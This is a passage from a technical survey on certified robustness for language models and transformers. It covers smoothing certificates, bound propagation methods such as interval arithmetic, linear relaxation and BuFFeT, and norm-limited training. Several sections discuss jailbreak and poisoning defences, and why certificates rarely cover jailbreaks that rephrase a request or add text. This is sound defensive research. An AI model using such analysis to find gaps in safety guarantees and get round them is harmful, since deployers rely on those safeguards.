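The best deletion rate depends on the text's length, since a long review can lose a larger share of its words and still make sense. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) therefore let the rate rise with length. In their main setting for IMDB, reviews of average length or longer keep about 23 words on average, whether they started with 250 words or 500. Inserting a word now also changes the deletion rate, which makes the proof harder, so Huang and colleagues derive new limits on the vote shares.

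They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer, on texts with random deletions. For each input, they used 1,000 copies to choose the class and another 4,000 to certify it at a 95% confidence level. The certified radius is measured in word edits and is zero for misclassified inputs. The times are for one A100 graphics processor.

| Dataset | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with AdaptDel | Mean certified radius | Time per text |
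|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (five star ratings) | 69.25% | 56.98% | 0.99 words | 2.1 s |
| IMDB | 93.48% | 87.99% | 2.86 words | 2.9 s |
| SpamAssassin (spam emails) | 98.02% | 97.73% | 6.25 words | 4.1 s |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 99.16% | 97.88% | 5.65 words | 3.2 s |

Accuracy falls most on Yelp, where the model has to choose among five ratings using the few words that remain. Spam is often recognisable from a handful of words, so heavy deletion does little harm to spam detection. A second version, AdaptDel+, searches for the best number of words to keep for each range of text lengths. On SpamAssassin it reached a mean radius of 12.35 words with 96.93% accuracy.

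Huang and colleagues also report improvements of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts that a typical certificate covers. This amounts to only a few more certified words, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million to ten million.

On IMDB, AdaptDel has both higher accuracy than LipsLev and a stronger guarantee, since a single word edit can replace every character in a word. However, LipsLev's certificate is certain rather than probabilistic, and it takes milliseconds to compute instead of seconds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran RS-Del on the networks they had trained for LipsLev. At one edit, RS-Del verified 4.60% on AG-News, compared with 38.80% for LipsLev, but it did better on SST-2, with 22.40% against 14.57%. The comparison favours LipsLev, because those networks had not been trained on texts with 90% of their characters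 missing.

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) apply smoothing to large language models that classify text and certify them against synonym substitution. They say the two main weaknesses of earlier methods are loose bounds and the computation that repeated sampling requires. They tighten the bounds by clustering the altered texts and filtering out those that no longer mean the same thing.

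### Greedy decoding

All these certificates cover a single prediction, but a language model makes one prediction per token of its answer. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the token with the highest score. Suppose the prompt moves by a distance $d$ and the first token's margin is large enough to certify it. The model then appends the same token to both versions of the prompt, so they are still a distance $d$ apart at the second step. The whole answer therefore stays the same if the margin exceeds $\sqrt2\,L\,d$ at every step.

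The certificate for a whole answer therefore depends on its smallest margin. If 199 tokens of an answer have a margin of 4 and one has a margin of 0.1, the model's Lipschitz bound must be below 0.07 to certify the answer at $d=1$. Without that one token, it would only need to be below 2.83. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) also uses the smallest margin over all positions in its sufficient condition for preserving a whole sequence in diffusion language models, which refine all positions together instead of writing from left to right.

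The margin can also be a difference in probability. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) studies speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. It proves that two distributions have the same most likely token if the top two probabilities in the first differ by more than $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The result holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to one model's outputs on two prompts. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 31% and 29%, the guarantee requires $\varepsilon$ to be below 0.0002.

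Such near-ties are common because there are usually several good ways to phrase a sentence. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which certifies models against tampering with their training data, gives an example in which the first word of an answer changes from "You" to "To". The change does not affect whether the answer is harmful, but it counts as a failure under a certificate for the exact tokens. The new word may also alter the rest of the answer, because each token influences the ones after it.

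A jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training, is rarely a small change to a request. It may rephrase the whole request or add paragraphs of text. At GPT-2's initialization, replacing 50 tokens moves the input by about 5.5. For the guarantee to cover that change, the whole model's Lipschitz bound would have to be below 0.64, even with a margin of 5 at every step. Adding paragraphs also changes the prompt's length, which puts the new prompt outside the ball at any radius.

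### Certifying properties of an answer

Methods for generative models usually certify something weaker than the exact wording. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) smooths a decision between "safe" and "harmful" by voting over random subsets of the prompt's tokens. If an attacker changes three tokens in a 100-token prompt and each subset keeps ten, about 73% of the subsets contain none of the changed tokens, so at most about 27% of the votes can change. A model that always processes the whole prompt lacks this protection because its input always includes the attacker's tokens.

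Some smoothing guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested two kinds of attack and found that their success rate falls exponentially with the number of changed characters but doesn't drop suddenly to zero. The paper replaces SmoothLLM's assumption with a more realistic one, a limit on the probability that an attack still works. This limit comes from measurements on known attacks, so a new kind of attack could exceed it.

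Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt. Their method, VALID, is for models with a narrow job, such as answering medical questions. It adds a small guide model, trained only on text from that field, which never sees the prompt:

1. The main model generates a response $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$, with probability $p(y\mid x)$.
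2. The guide model computes its own probability $g(y)$ for the same response.
3. The system returns the response only if $p(y\mid x)\le 2^{aN}g(y)$, where the deployer chooses the threshold $a$.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then declines to answer.

In any one attempt, the system can return $y$ only if the main model generates it and it passes the test. The probability of that is at most $2^{aN}g(y)$, so over all attempts it is at most

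$$T\,2^{aN}\,g(y).$$

The bound does not depend on the prompt, so it holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks. Suppose a response about tax fraud has 20 tokens and the guide gives each a probability of about $2^{-10}$. With $a=5$ and one attempt, the probability that the system returns this response is at most $2^{100}\times2^{-200}$, or about $10^{-30}$.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide about one-fortieth its size. Without the guide, Llama scored 73.4% on the PubMedQA benchmark. When they set the threshold so that no off-topic response in their test set could have a probability above $10^{-5}$, the score fell to 66.7%. With a limit of $10^{-10}$, it fell to 47.7% because the guide rejected more correct answers.

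These limits apply to one exact response at a time. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden response per year. This limit is right for a single forbidden response, but with a list of 1,000, the total probability of producing any of them could be 1,000 times as high. A harmful answer can be worded in far more than 1,000 ways, and Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits for all of them is infeasible.

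The guide also can't detect whether a response suits the question. "Once a year" is a sensible reply to someone who asks a tax chatbot how often a tax report is due, but the system might give the same reply to someone who asks how often to shower.

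## Bound propagation through the feed-forward sublayer

A Lipschitz bound over all inputs must account for the steepest part of a network, even if that part is far from the text being certified. Bound propagation computes limits for only one region of inputs. It starts with limits on the input, uses them to derive limits on every value in the first layer, and repeats this layer by layer up to the output scores. If the predicted class still scores higher than every other class in the worst case these limits allow, no input in the region can change the prediction.

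In a feed-forward sublayer, we can often prove from the bounds that a ReLU unit stays on or off throughout the region. The sublayer is then much simpler there than you would expect from its two matrix norms.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest limits are intervals. Suppose that each input entry $x_j$ lies within a distance $r_j$ of a centre $c_j$. Multiplying by a matrix $W$ and adding a bias $b$ gives intervals with

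$$\text{centre } Wc+b,\qquad \text{radius } |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $W$. The radius follows from the row-sum argument for the maximum norm, with a separate radius for each input entry.

ReLU never decreases, so it maps an interval $[l,u]$ to the interval $[\text{ReLU}(l), \text{ReLU}(u)]$. GELU falls to a minimum of about −0.17 at an input of about −0.75, then rises. If the input interval contains that point, the lower bound on the output is that minimum. Otherwise, it is the smaller of $\text{GELU}(l)$ and $\text{GELU}(u)$. The upper bound is always the larger of the two.

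A gated sublayer also multiplies two varying numbers. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) give the rule for bounding such products in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, where they needed it for the gates of an older kind of language network. A product reaches its extreme values when both factors are at an end of their intervals, so four multiplications are enough to find them. The rule gives finite limits for SwiGLU on any bounded region, even though SwiGLU has no Lipschitz bound over all inputs.

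### What intervals lose

Consider a sublayer with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

At the input $(2,\,0.5)$ the output is $2.5-1.5=1$. If each input coordinate can move by up to 0.1, both hidden entries have radius 0.2, so they lie between 2.3 and 2.7 and between 1.3 and 1.7. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Subtracting the second interval from the first adds their radii, so interval arithmetic gives an output range of $1\pm0.4$.

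The true range is half as wide, $1\pm0.2$, because both units stay on throughout the region and the function there is $(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=2x_2$. The interval's lower limit of 0.6 would require the first hidden entry to be 2.3, which requires $x_1=1.9$, and the second to be 1.7, which requires $x_1=2.1$. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it treats the two hidden entries as independent.

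The product bound in the maximum norm also gives $\pm0.4$, because both matrices have a largest absolute row sum of 2 and $2\times2\times0.1=0.4$. The Euclidean product bound is a little tighter here. Both spectral norms are $\sqrt2$ and the corners of the region are 0.141 from its centre, so the output can move by at most about 0.28.

With ReLU, interval bounds are never looser than the maximum-norm product bound, and they are tighter wherever units stay inactive. At $(-2,\,0.5)$, both hidden entries are negative throughout the region, so interval arithmetic proves that the output is exactly 0, while the product bound allows $\pm0.4$.

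Treating entries as independent makes the bounds looser as the sublayer gets wider. In a sublayer at GPT-2's basic initialization, with a normalised input whose entries have a standard deviation of 1, a typical hidden entry has an interval radius of $12.3\,\varepsilon$ if every input entry can move by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. GELU's slope at these hidden entries averages about ½, and the absolute weights in a row of the down-projection sum to about 49, so the output intervals have a radius of about $300\,\varepsilon$. But the weights have random signs, so most of the movement cancels, and no input in the region can move a typical output entry by more than about $8\,\varepsilon$. The intervals are therefore more than 30 times too wide after one sublayer, and each further sublayer widens them again.

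### Linear relaxation of ReLU

Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs that hidden units share. Instead of two fixed limits, it gives each hidden unit two straight lines, one that never rises above the activation on the unit's interval and one that never falls below it. If the value $z$ before the activation lies in $[l,u]$, there are three cases for ReLU:

1. If $l\ge0$, the unit is always on, and both lines are $z$.
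2. If $u\le0$, the unit is always off, and both lines are 0.
3. If the interval contains zero in its interior, then for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The upper line joins the two endpoints of the graph. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) choose $\alpha=1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and $\alpha=0$ otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines.

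To find the lowest possible lead of the predicted class, the certifier works backwards from the scores:

1. It writes the lead as a linear function of the last hidden layer.
2. It replaces each hidden entry with its lower line if the entry has a positive coefficient, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative.
3. It substitutes $z=W_{\text{in}}x+b$ and adds up the coefficients of each input entry. Terms with opposite signs cancel here.
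4. It repeats this for earlier layers until it has a linear function $w^\top x+k$ of the model's input.

Over all inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$, the lowest value of that function is

$$w^\top x_0+k-\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*,$$

where $\|w\|_*$ is the Euclidean length of $w$ if the region is a Euclidean ball, and the sum of its absolute entries if each coordinate can move by $\varepsilon$ separately.

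In the example at $(2,\,0.5)$, both units are always on, so the lines are exact. The coefficients of $x_1$ cancel and those of $x_2$ add up to 2, so linear relaxation gives the true range of $1\pm0.2$. A local Lipschitz bound gives the same answer once the intervals show that both units stay on. The Jacobian is then the single row $(0,\,2)$, and the output moves by at most $2\times0.1$.

Linear relaxation introduces an error at units that can switch between active and inactive. At $(0.5,\,0.5)$, with each coordinate again free to vary by 0.1, the second hidden entry $z$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Its upper line is $0.5z+0.1$ and its lower line is $z$. The true output range is 0.8 to 1.2, while linear relaxation gives 0.7 to 1.2 and interval arithmetic gives 0.6 to 1.2. The relaxation's lower bound is too low because the upper line is 0.1 above ReLU at $z=0$.

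### GELU and products

Shi and colleagues don't treat GELU, but their approach also works for it. GELU curves upwards between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$ and downwards outside that range. On an interval within the range, the line through the endpoints is an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. On an interval entirely outside it, the roles reverse. If the interval contains one of the two inflection points, $\pm\sqrt2$, a short numerical search can find a valid tangent, as Shi and colleagues do for tanh.

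For narrow intervals the lines fit GELU closely. Between −0.2 and 0.2, the upper line is about $0.5z+0.016$ and the tangent at zero is $0.5z$, so they are 0.016 apart. Halving the interval makes this gap four times smaller, while the corresponding gap for ReLU only halves. However, a ReLU unit that stays on or off adds no error, whereas almost every GELU unit adds a little.

Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, so a certifier also has to bound products of two varying numbers. Shi and colleagues use planes. If $x$ lies in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y,u_y]$, then $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$ and $(x-l_x)(u_y-y)$ can't be negative. Multiplying out gives

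$$l_y x+l_x y-l_x l_y\ \le\ xy\ \le\ u_y x+l_x y-l_x u_y.$$

Each plane is furthest from the true product at one corner of the region, where the gap is $(u_x-l_x)(u_y-l_y)$. The same planes would work for the multiplication in a gated feed-forward sublayer.

Working backwards through attention takes a lot of computation because every token depends on every other token. Shi and colleagues therefore carry the linear functions forwards through attention and backwards through everything else. For $m$ sublayers and $n$ tokens, this reduces the number of coefficient matrices from order $m^2n^2$ to order $m^2n$ if only a few words change.

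Propagating bounds backward matters in the feed-forward sublayers because a backward pass multiplies by each matrix $W$ itself, which preserves cancellation. A forward pass carries an upper and a lower linear function for each hidden entry, and every $W$ multiplies the difference between them by $|W|$, as in interval arithmetic.

### Early certificates for text

The first certificates of this kind for text date from 2019 and covered models far smaller than today's. Jia and colleagues allowed an attacker to replace every word of a text at once, each with one of up to eight similar words that also fit the context. The median film review in the IMDB dataset had $10^{31}$ possible versions, too many to check individually. For each position, they computed the smallest box that contained the vectors of all permitted words, then propagated the resulting intervals through the network.

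A box can be much larger than the set of word vectors it encloses, especially if they lie along a diagonal. Jia and colleagues therefore passed each pre-trained vector through a small learned layer before drawing the box. They trained the whole model to reduce the worst loss that the intervals allowed, which encouraged this layer to arrange the permitted substitutes so that a box fitted them closely. They also enlarged the boxes gradually during training.

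The trained models kept 75% accuracy on IMDB when an attack chose the substitutions. Ordinary training gave 8%, and adding altered texts to the training data gave 35%. On SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 75%, 41% and 71%, in the same order. These are accuracies under attack, so they are upper limits on certified accuracy. The models were shallow. One averaged the word vectors and applied a feed-forward network with a 100-entry hidden state.

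Boxes are wasteful if the attacker can change only a few symbols, because a box around every position covers texts in which all the words have changed. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, found a smaller region. If a text with one substitution differs from the original by $d_1$, and a text with another substitution by $d_2$, then

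$$x_0+d_1+d_2=\tfrac12(x_0+2d_1)+\tfrac12(x_0+2d_2).$$

A text with both substitutions is therefore the average of two points, each made by applying one of the substitutions and doubling how far it moves the input. To cover up to $k$ substitutions, it is enough to multiply each single movement by $k$ and take all weighted averages of the resulting points and the original. The largest and smallest values of a matrix product over this region occur at its corners, so Huang and colleagues (not the AdaptDel group) evaluated the first layer at each corner and used intervals for the later layers.

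They trained shallow convolutional networks to withstand three substitutions and tested them with one to six, on film-review sentences (SST) and news topics (AG News). Verified accuracy was much higher than with ordinary training, and accuracy on unaltered text changed little. After the first layer, computing the bounds takes about as long as two forward passes. An exhaustive check needs one pass for each altered text. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 versions with up to three typos on neighbouring keys.

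Neither approach carried over to deep transformers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) lists no result for interval training on BERT, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use.

### Linear relaxation on small transformers

Shi and colleagues describe their 2020 method as the first for verifying transformers. They trained models with one to three layers, an attention width of 256, a feed-forward width of 512, and ReLU activations to label Yelp reviews or SST sentences as positive or negative. They then let one word's embedding vary within a ball and searched for the largest radius they could certify.

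The table gives average Euclidean radii over ten correctly classified texts. The last column is the distance to the nearest actual word that changes the prediction.

| Dataset | Layers | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Nearest word that changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | $2.2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | $7.1\times10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
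| SST | 1 | $2.7\times10^{-4}$ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | $3.8\times10^{-7}$ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | $6.7\times10^{-10}$ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each additional layer divides the interval radius by between 300 and 1,400. Linear relaxation loses much less, but on Yelp its radius still falls from 48% of the last column to 7% over three layers. The true radius lies between the last two columns, because a vector that corresponds to no word could change the prediction at a shorter distance. Allowing two words to move at once roughly halved the certified radii.

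Interval propagation gives the same radii for every norm that Shi and colleagues tried, because it encloses each region in a box. A box with radius $\varepsilon$ per coordinate contains the Euclidean ball of that radius, but in 256 dimensions its corners are 16 times as far from the center as the ball's surface. Linear relaxation doesn't have to cover those corners, because its last step uses the norm that defines the region.

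Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues introduced the next major method, DeepT, in 2021. It represents each number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which lies between −1 and 1. In the feed-forward example, the inputs are $x_1=2+0.1e_1$ and $x_2=0.5+0.1e_2$. The hidden entries are then $2.5+0.1e_1+0.1e_2$ and $1.5+0.1e_1-0.1e_2$, and their difference is $1+0.2e_2$, which gives the exact range of 0.8 to 1.2. A ReLU unit whose input can be positive or negative adds a new symbol for its approximation error, so the number of symbols grows with depth.

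A region described in this way is called a zonotope, and DeepT's multi-norm version can also limit a group of noise symbols jointly, for example by their Euclidean length. DeepT also reduces the number of noise symbols to save time, and tightens the limits by using the fact that attention weights add up to 1 (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022, *Are Transformers More Robust?*).

### BuFFeT

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, May 2026) presents BuFFeT, a method that improves on Shi and colleagues' planes for bounding products. BuFFeT starts from the fact that a product has two equally good upper planes, while Shi and colleagues always use the same one. For example, if $q$ and $k$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $qk\le q$ and $qk\le k$.

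Any weighted average of the two planes is also valid, and the best weight depends on the rest of the calculation. Suppose a later step subtracts $\tfrac12(q+k)$ from the product. With the plane $q$, the upper limit on the result is $\tfrac12(q-k)$, which can be as large as ½. With the average of the two planes, the upper limit is 0, which is the true maximum.

Liu and colleagues write the smaller of the two planes as one plane minus a ReLU, then apply the ReLU relaxation described above, whose free slope $\alpha$ becomes the weight. A fast version of BuFFeT uses a simple rule to set the weight for each product to 0 or 1. A slower version adjusts all the weights by gradient descent to raise the lower limit on the margin. This limit is valid for any weights between 0 and 1, so the search can stop as soon as the limit is positive.

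The experiments covered ten models, with 140 tasks for each. Eight were standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers and a width of 512, trained on SST or Yelp. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. In each task, one word's embedding could move by a limited $\ell_1$ distance. The baseline was Shi and colleagues' method.

BuFFeT barely improved on the baseline for one-layer models. With six layers, the fast version verified a radius up to 1.8 times the baseline's, and the slow version up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the radius was up to about 2.7 times the baseline's. These figures are the largest improvements on single tasks, not averages. The slow version did worse than the baseline on only one task, and the fast version did worse on a few.

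BuFFeT tightens the bounds for attention but not for the feed-forward sublayers. The standard models' normalisation steps subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the certified radii don't apply to transformers with ordinary normalisation.

### Feed-forward error and attention error

Neither Shi and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured how much of the remaining error comes from the feed-forward sublayers and how much from attention, and their comparisons give only partial evidence about this split.

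Shi and colleagues tested three versions of their method on models with a quarter of the usual width. Carrying bounds forwards through the whole model gave an average Euclidean radius of 0.599 on Yelp. Working backwards through everything except attention raised it to 0.946, an increase of 58%, compared with 20% on SST. Working backwards through attention as well added at most 0.2% to the radius and increased the time from about 25 seconds to 140 or more. Cancellation in the feed-forward sublayers and the other linear steps therefore matters a lot, but this comparison doesn't show how much error the lines that bound ReLU still cause.

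BuFFeT's results show that the planes for products cause a substantial part of the error in some six-layer models, and the softmax inside attention adds further error. On a three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, the slow version of BuFFeT raised the lower bound on the margin by 0.46% on average. A tighter softmax bound from earlier work raised it by 1.18%, and the two together raised it by 1.61%. These gains are small, but they are gains in the margin at one radius, so they can't be compared directly with gains in the radius itself.

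The size of the region doesn't obviously affect which component contributes more error. If the region shrinks by a factor of ten, the error in each product falls by a factor of about 100, because it depends on the widths of two intervals. The error of a ReLU unit that can switch falls only tenfold, but about a tenth as many units can still switch, so the total ReLU error also falls by a factor of about 100. Which component contributes more then depends on the trained weights.

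A direct test would be to optimise the ReLU slopes in the feed-forward sublayers the way BuFFeT optimises its planes. Liu and colleagues took the method from earlier work on ordinary ReLU networks, so it should be straightforward to apply to these sublayers.

Normalisation can loosen the bounds more than either component. Shi and colleagues also tested one-layer Yelp models with standard LayerNorm. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% instead of 91.5%, but the average certified radius fell from 0.483 to 0.019. The nearest word that changed the prediction was also much further away, at 15.4 instead of 1.0, so the certified share of that distance fell from 48% to about 0.1%. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, so a certifier needs a lower bound on it. If an entry could lie on either side of the mean, the relaxation can only guarantee that its squared deviation is at least zero. When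 this happens to many entries, the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes tiny and the output bounds become very wide.

### Cost compared with Lipschitz certificates

A global Lipschitz bound covers every input at once, but bound propagation has to start again for each one, and finding the largest certified radius takes a series of attempts at different radii. Liu and colleagues report these average times per task on two A6000 graphics processors:

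| Model | Baseline | BuFFeT, fast version | BuFFeT, slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| SST, 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| SST, 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| Yelp, 6 layers | 8.1 s | 9.4 s | 673 s |
| SST, TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

Going from three layers to six multiplied the baseline's time by about 11 on SST and 9 on Yelp. If each further doubling of depth had the same effect, a 48-layer model of the same width would take 1.5 to 4 hours per task. Memory would also be a problem. In the smallest GPT-2, working backwards through one up-projection requires a 3,072 × 768 matrix of coefficients for each token. With 1,024 tokens and separate coefficients for the upper and lower limits, these matrices would take up about 19 GB in 32-bit numbers for a single sublayer.

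Exact verification is even harder. Liao and colleagues replaced softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear, so that a general-purpose optimiser could find the smallest input change that alters the prediction. They applied this to a lane-departure warning system for cars, not to text. Their transformers were generally more accurate than ordinary feed-forward networks of similar size but tended to be less robust.

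Bound propagation requires extra computation, but it certifies usefully large radii on small transformers with ordinary dot-product attention, which has no global Lipschitz bound. The whole-model Lipschitz bound for Newhouse and colleagues' language model was far too large to certify anything. These results can't be compared directly because the models differ too much, and neither Shi and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues computed a Lipschitz certificate for their own models.

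The two approaches can also be combined. Intervals for the hidden entries show which units can switch and how large the factors in a gated sublayer can become, and a local Lipschitz bound can use this information. The combination would take less computation than full linear relaxation, because a norm replaces the separate coefficients for each hidden unit. However, multiplying the norms of successive sublayers loses the cancellation between them, which a backward pass can preserve.

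## Training models to have small bounds

Ordinary training doesn't limit the norms of a model's weight matrices, so any certificate computed afterwards depends on whatever norms result. Training can instead be designed to keep the norms small. Halving the norms of both projections in a feed-forward sublayer divides its two-matrix bound by four. How much accuracy the model loses when its norms are kept small is an open question.

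### Limiting the norm of one matrix

A training step can raise a weight matrix's spectral norm. Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways of pushing the norm back down, including two versions of spectral capping. The methods differ mainly in what they do to singular values other than the largest. The table shows the effect of one ideal application of each method to a matrix with singular values 3, 2 and 0.5, when the desired limit is 1.

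| Method | Effect on the matrix | New singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 10% | shrinks the whole matrix | 2.7, 1.8, 0.45 |
| Spectral weight decay of 10% | shrinks only the largest singular value | 2.7, 2, 0.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | divides the matrix by its spectral norm | 1, 0.67, 0.17 |
| Spectral hammer | sets the largest singular value to the limit | 2, 1, 0.5 |
| Spectral capping | lowers all singular values above the limit | 1, 1, 0.5 |
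| Orthogonalisation | moves all singular values to 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The spectral hammer does not meet the limit here because it lowers only the largest singular value, and a second one was also too large. Spectral normalisation meets the limit but also shrinks singular values that were already well below it. Spectral capping lowers only the values that are too large. The bound for a gated sublayer also depends on row norms, so limiting those can lower it further.

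The result also depends on how accurately the method estimates the norm. In their largest experiments, Newhouse and colleagues used only two rounds of power iteration per training step for spectral normalisation. Because power iteration underestimates the norm, the matrices' actual norms ended up about 10% above the intended limit. A certificate therefore has to use the norms of the trained matrices, not the intended limit.

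### Orthogonal weights

If all singular values of an up-projection are 1, its columns are perpendicular and have length 1, so it preserves the length of every input. A down-projection whose singular values are all 1 never lengthens a vector. With ReLU between them, the two-matrix bound is 1.

Brau and colleagues sort the methods for building such networks by where the constraint enters. One option is a penalty in the loss. Parseval networks (2017) penalise the squared entries of $W^\top W-I$, which are all zero when the columns are perpendicular and have length 1. A gradient step of the right size on this penalty alone turns each singular value $\sigma$ into

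$$1.5\,\sigma-0.5\,\sigma^3.$$

Starting from 0.5, successive steps give 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Only a few such steps fit into each training update, and the task gradient keeps moving the weights away again. The norm therefore stays close to 1 but may exceed it.

Another option is to train a free matrix $\theta$ and compute the weights from it with a formula that never gives a norm above 1. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta-\theta^\top$ is always orthogonal. In two dimensions it is a rotation, and training only changes the angle. A formula called AOL divides column $i$ of $\theta$ by the square root of $\sum_j|\theta^\top\theta|_{ij}$. For the matrix

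$$\theta=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

these sums are 3 and 10, and the rescaled matrix has a spectral norm of exactly 1. In general, AOL guarantees a norm of at most 1 without power iteration, so there is no estimate that could turn out too low.

The optimiser can also enforce the constraint. It starts from an orthogonal matrix, removes the part of the gradient that would destroy orthogonality, and moves along a curved path through the set of orthogonal matrices, so the weights stay orthogonal in exact arithmetic.

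### Weight decay and Muon

Weight decay multiplies the weights by $1-\lambda\eta$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. This alone doesn't limit the norm, because the gradient update may add more than the decay removes. Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, closes this gap by making each update nearly orthogonal before applying it. The update then has a spectral norm of at most $\eta$, and the triangle inequality gives

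$$\|W_{\text{new}}\|\le(1-\lambda\eta)\,\|W\|+\eta.$$

If $\|W\|$ is at most $1/\lambda$, the right-hand side is at most $1/\lambda-\eta+\eta=1/\lambda$, so the norm stays within that limit. If the norm starts higher, each step multiplies its excess over $1/\lambda$ by at most $1-\lambda\eta$. With $\lambda=0.1$, each projection has a norm of at most 10, and the two-matrix bound with ReLU is at most 100.

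Newhouse et al. credit this observation to Pethick et al. Chen et al. (2026) reach a matching conclusion from optimisation theory in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, showing that Muon with weight decay implicitly solves an optimisation problem with a constraint on the spectral norms.

The same argument gives an almost useless limit for Adam, the more common optimiser. Adam rescales each entry of the update separately, to a size of roughly $\eta$. If all the entries of a 3,072 × 768 update have the same sign and size $\eta$, the update's spectral norm is $\eta\sqrt{3072\times768} = 1536\,\eta$, and the limit on the weights' spectral norm is $1536/\lambda$.

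Muon's own limit is also slightly higher than $1/\lambda$ in practice, because Muon orthogonalises only approximately. In their language-model experiments, Newhouse and colleagues used a version whose updates exceed the intended norm by at most 14.5%, and they allowed another 5% for rounding, which would put the limit at about $1.2/\lambda$.

The norms can still change freely below the limit. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* describes Muon as only half-aligned with the theory of stable training, because it controls the updates but lets the weights drift. The paper's own optimiser constrains both.

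### Soft capping

Exact capping requires a singular value decomposition after every step, which is slow. Newhouse and colleagues approximate it with two polynomials that need only matrix multiplications. The first maps each singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma-\alpha\sigma^3$, and the second maps the result $\tau$ to $\tau+\alpha\tau^3$. The cubic terms cancel, so together they reduce $\sigma$ by roughly $3\alpha^2\sigma^5$, which is tiny for small singular values. With $\alpha=0.1$, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while 0.2 falls only to 0.19999.

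The strength $\alpha$ has to match the size of the updates. A singular value at the limit $\sigma_{\max}$ can grow to $\sigma_{\max}+\eta$ in one Muon step, and solving a quartic equation gives the smallest $\alpha$ that brings it back to $\sigma_{\max}$. Newhouse and colleagues prove that the norm then never exceeds the limit. Because $\alpha$ shrinks with the learning rate, the method doesn't keep shrinking the weights when the updates become small. It can still shrink them more than necessary, since $\alpha$ is chosen for updates that point in the worst direction.

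### Small networks with norm limits

To compare the methods, Newhouse and colleagues trained about 1,600 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of colour photographs, and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's plays. On both tasks, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW (Adam with weight decay) at a smaller Lipschitz bound. Of the methods they combined with Muon on the image task, only spectral normalisation and the two versions of capping came within one percentage point of ordinary weight decay's accuracy, and all three had a smaller Lipschitz bound.

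They then attacked two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate on unaltered images. One was trained with Muon and soft capping and had a bound of 15.2, while the other was trained with AdamW and weight decay and had a bound of 7,618.8. On 2,000 test images, the first classifier's accuracy fell more slowly as the attacks grew stronger.

Both bounds are in RMS units. The inputs have 3,072 entries and the outputs have 10, so the Euclidean bounds are $\sqrt{10/3072}$ times as large, about 0.87 and 435. A margin of 1 would certify a radius of 0.82 for the first network and 0.0016 for the second. But the second network was more confident on unaltered images, so its margins were probably larger. The certified radii may therefore differ by less than the bounds do. The experiment measured accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy. An accuracy of 45% is also low for this dataset.

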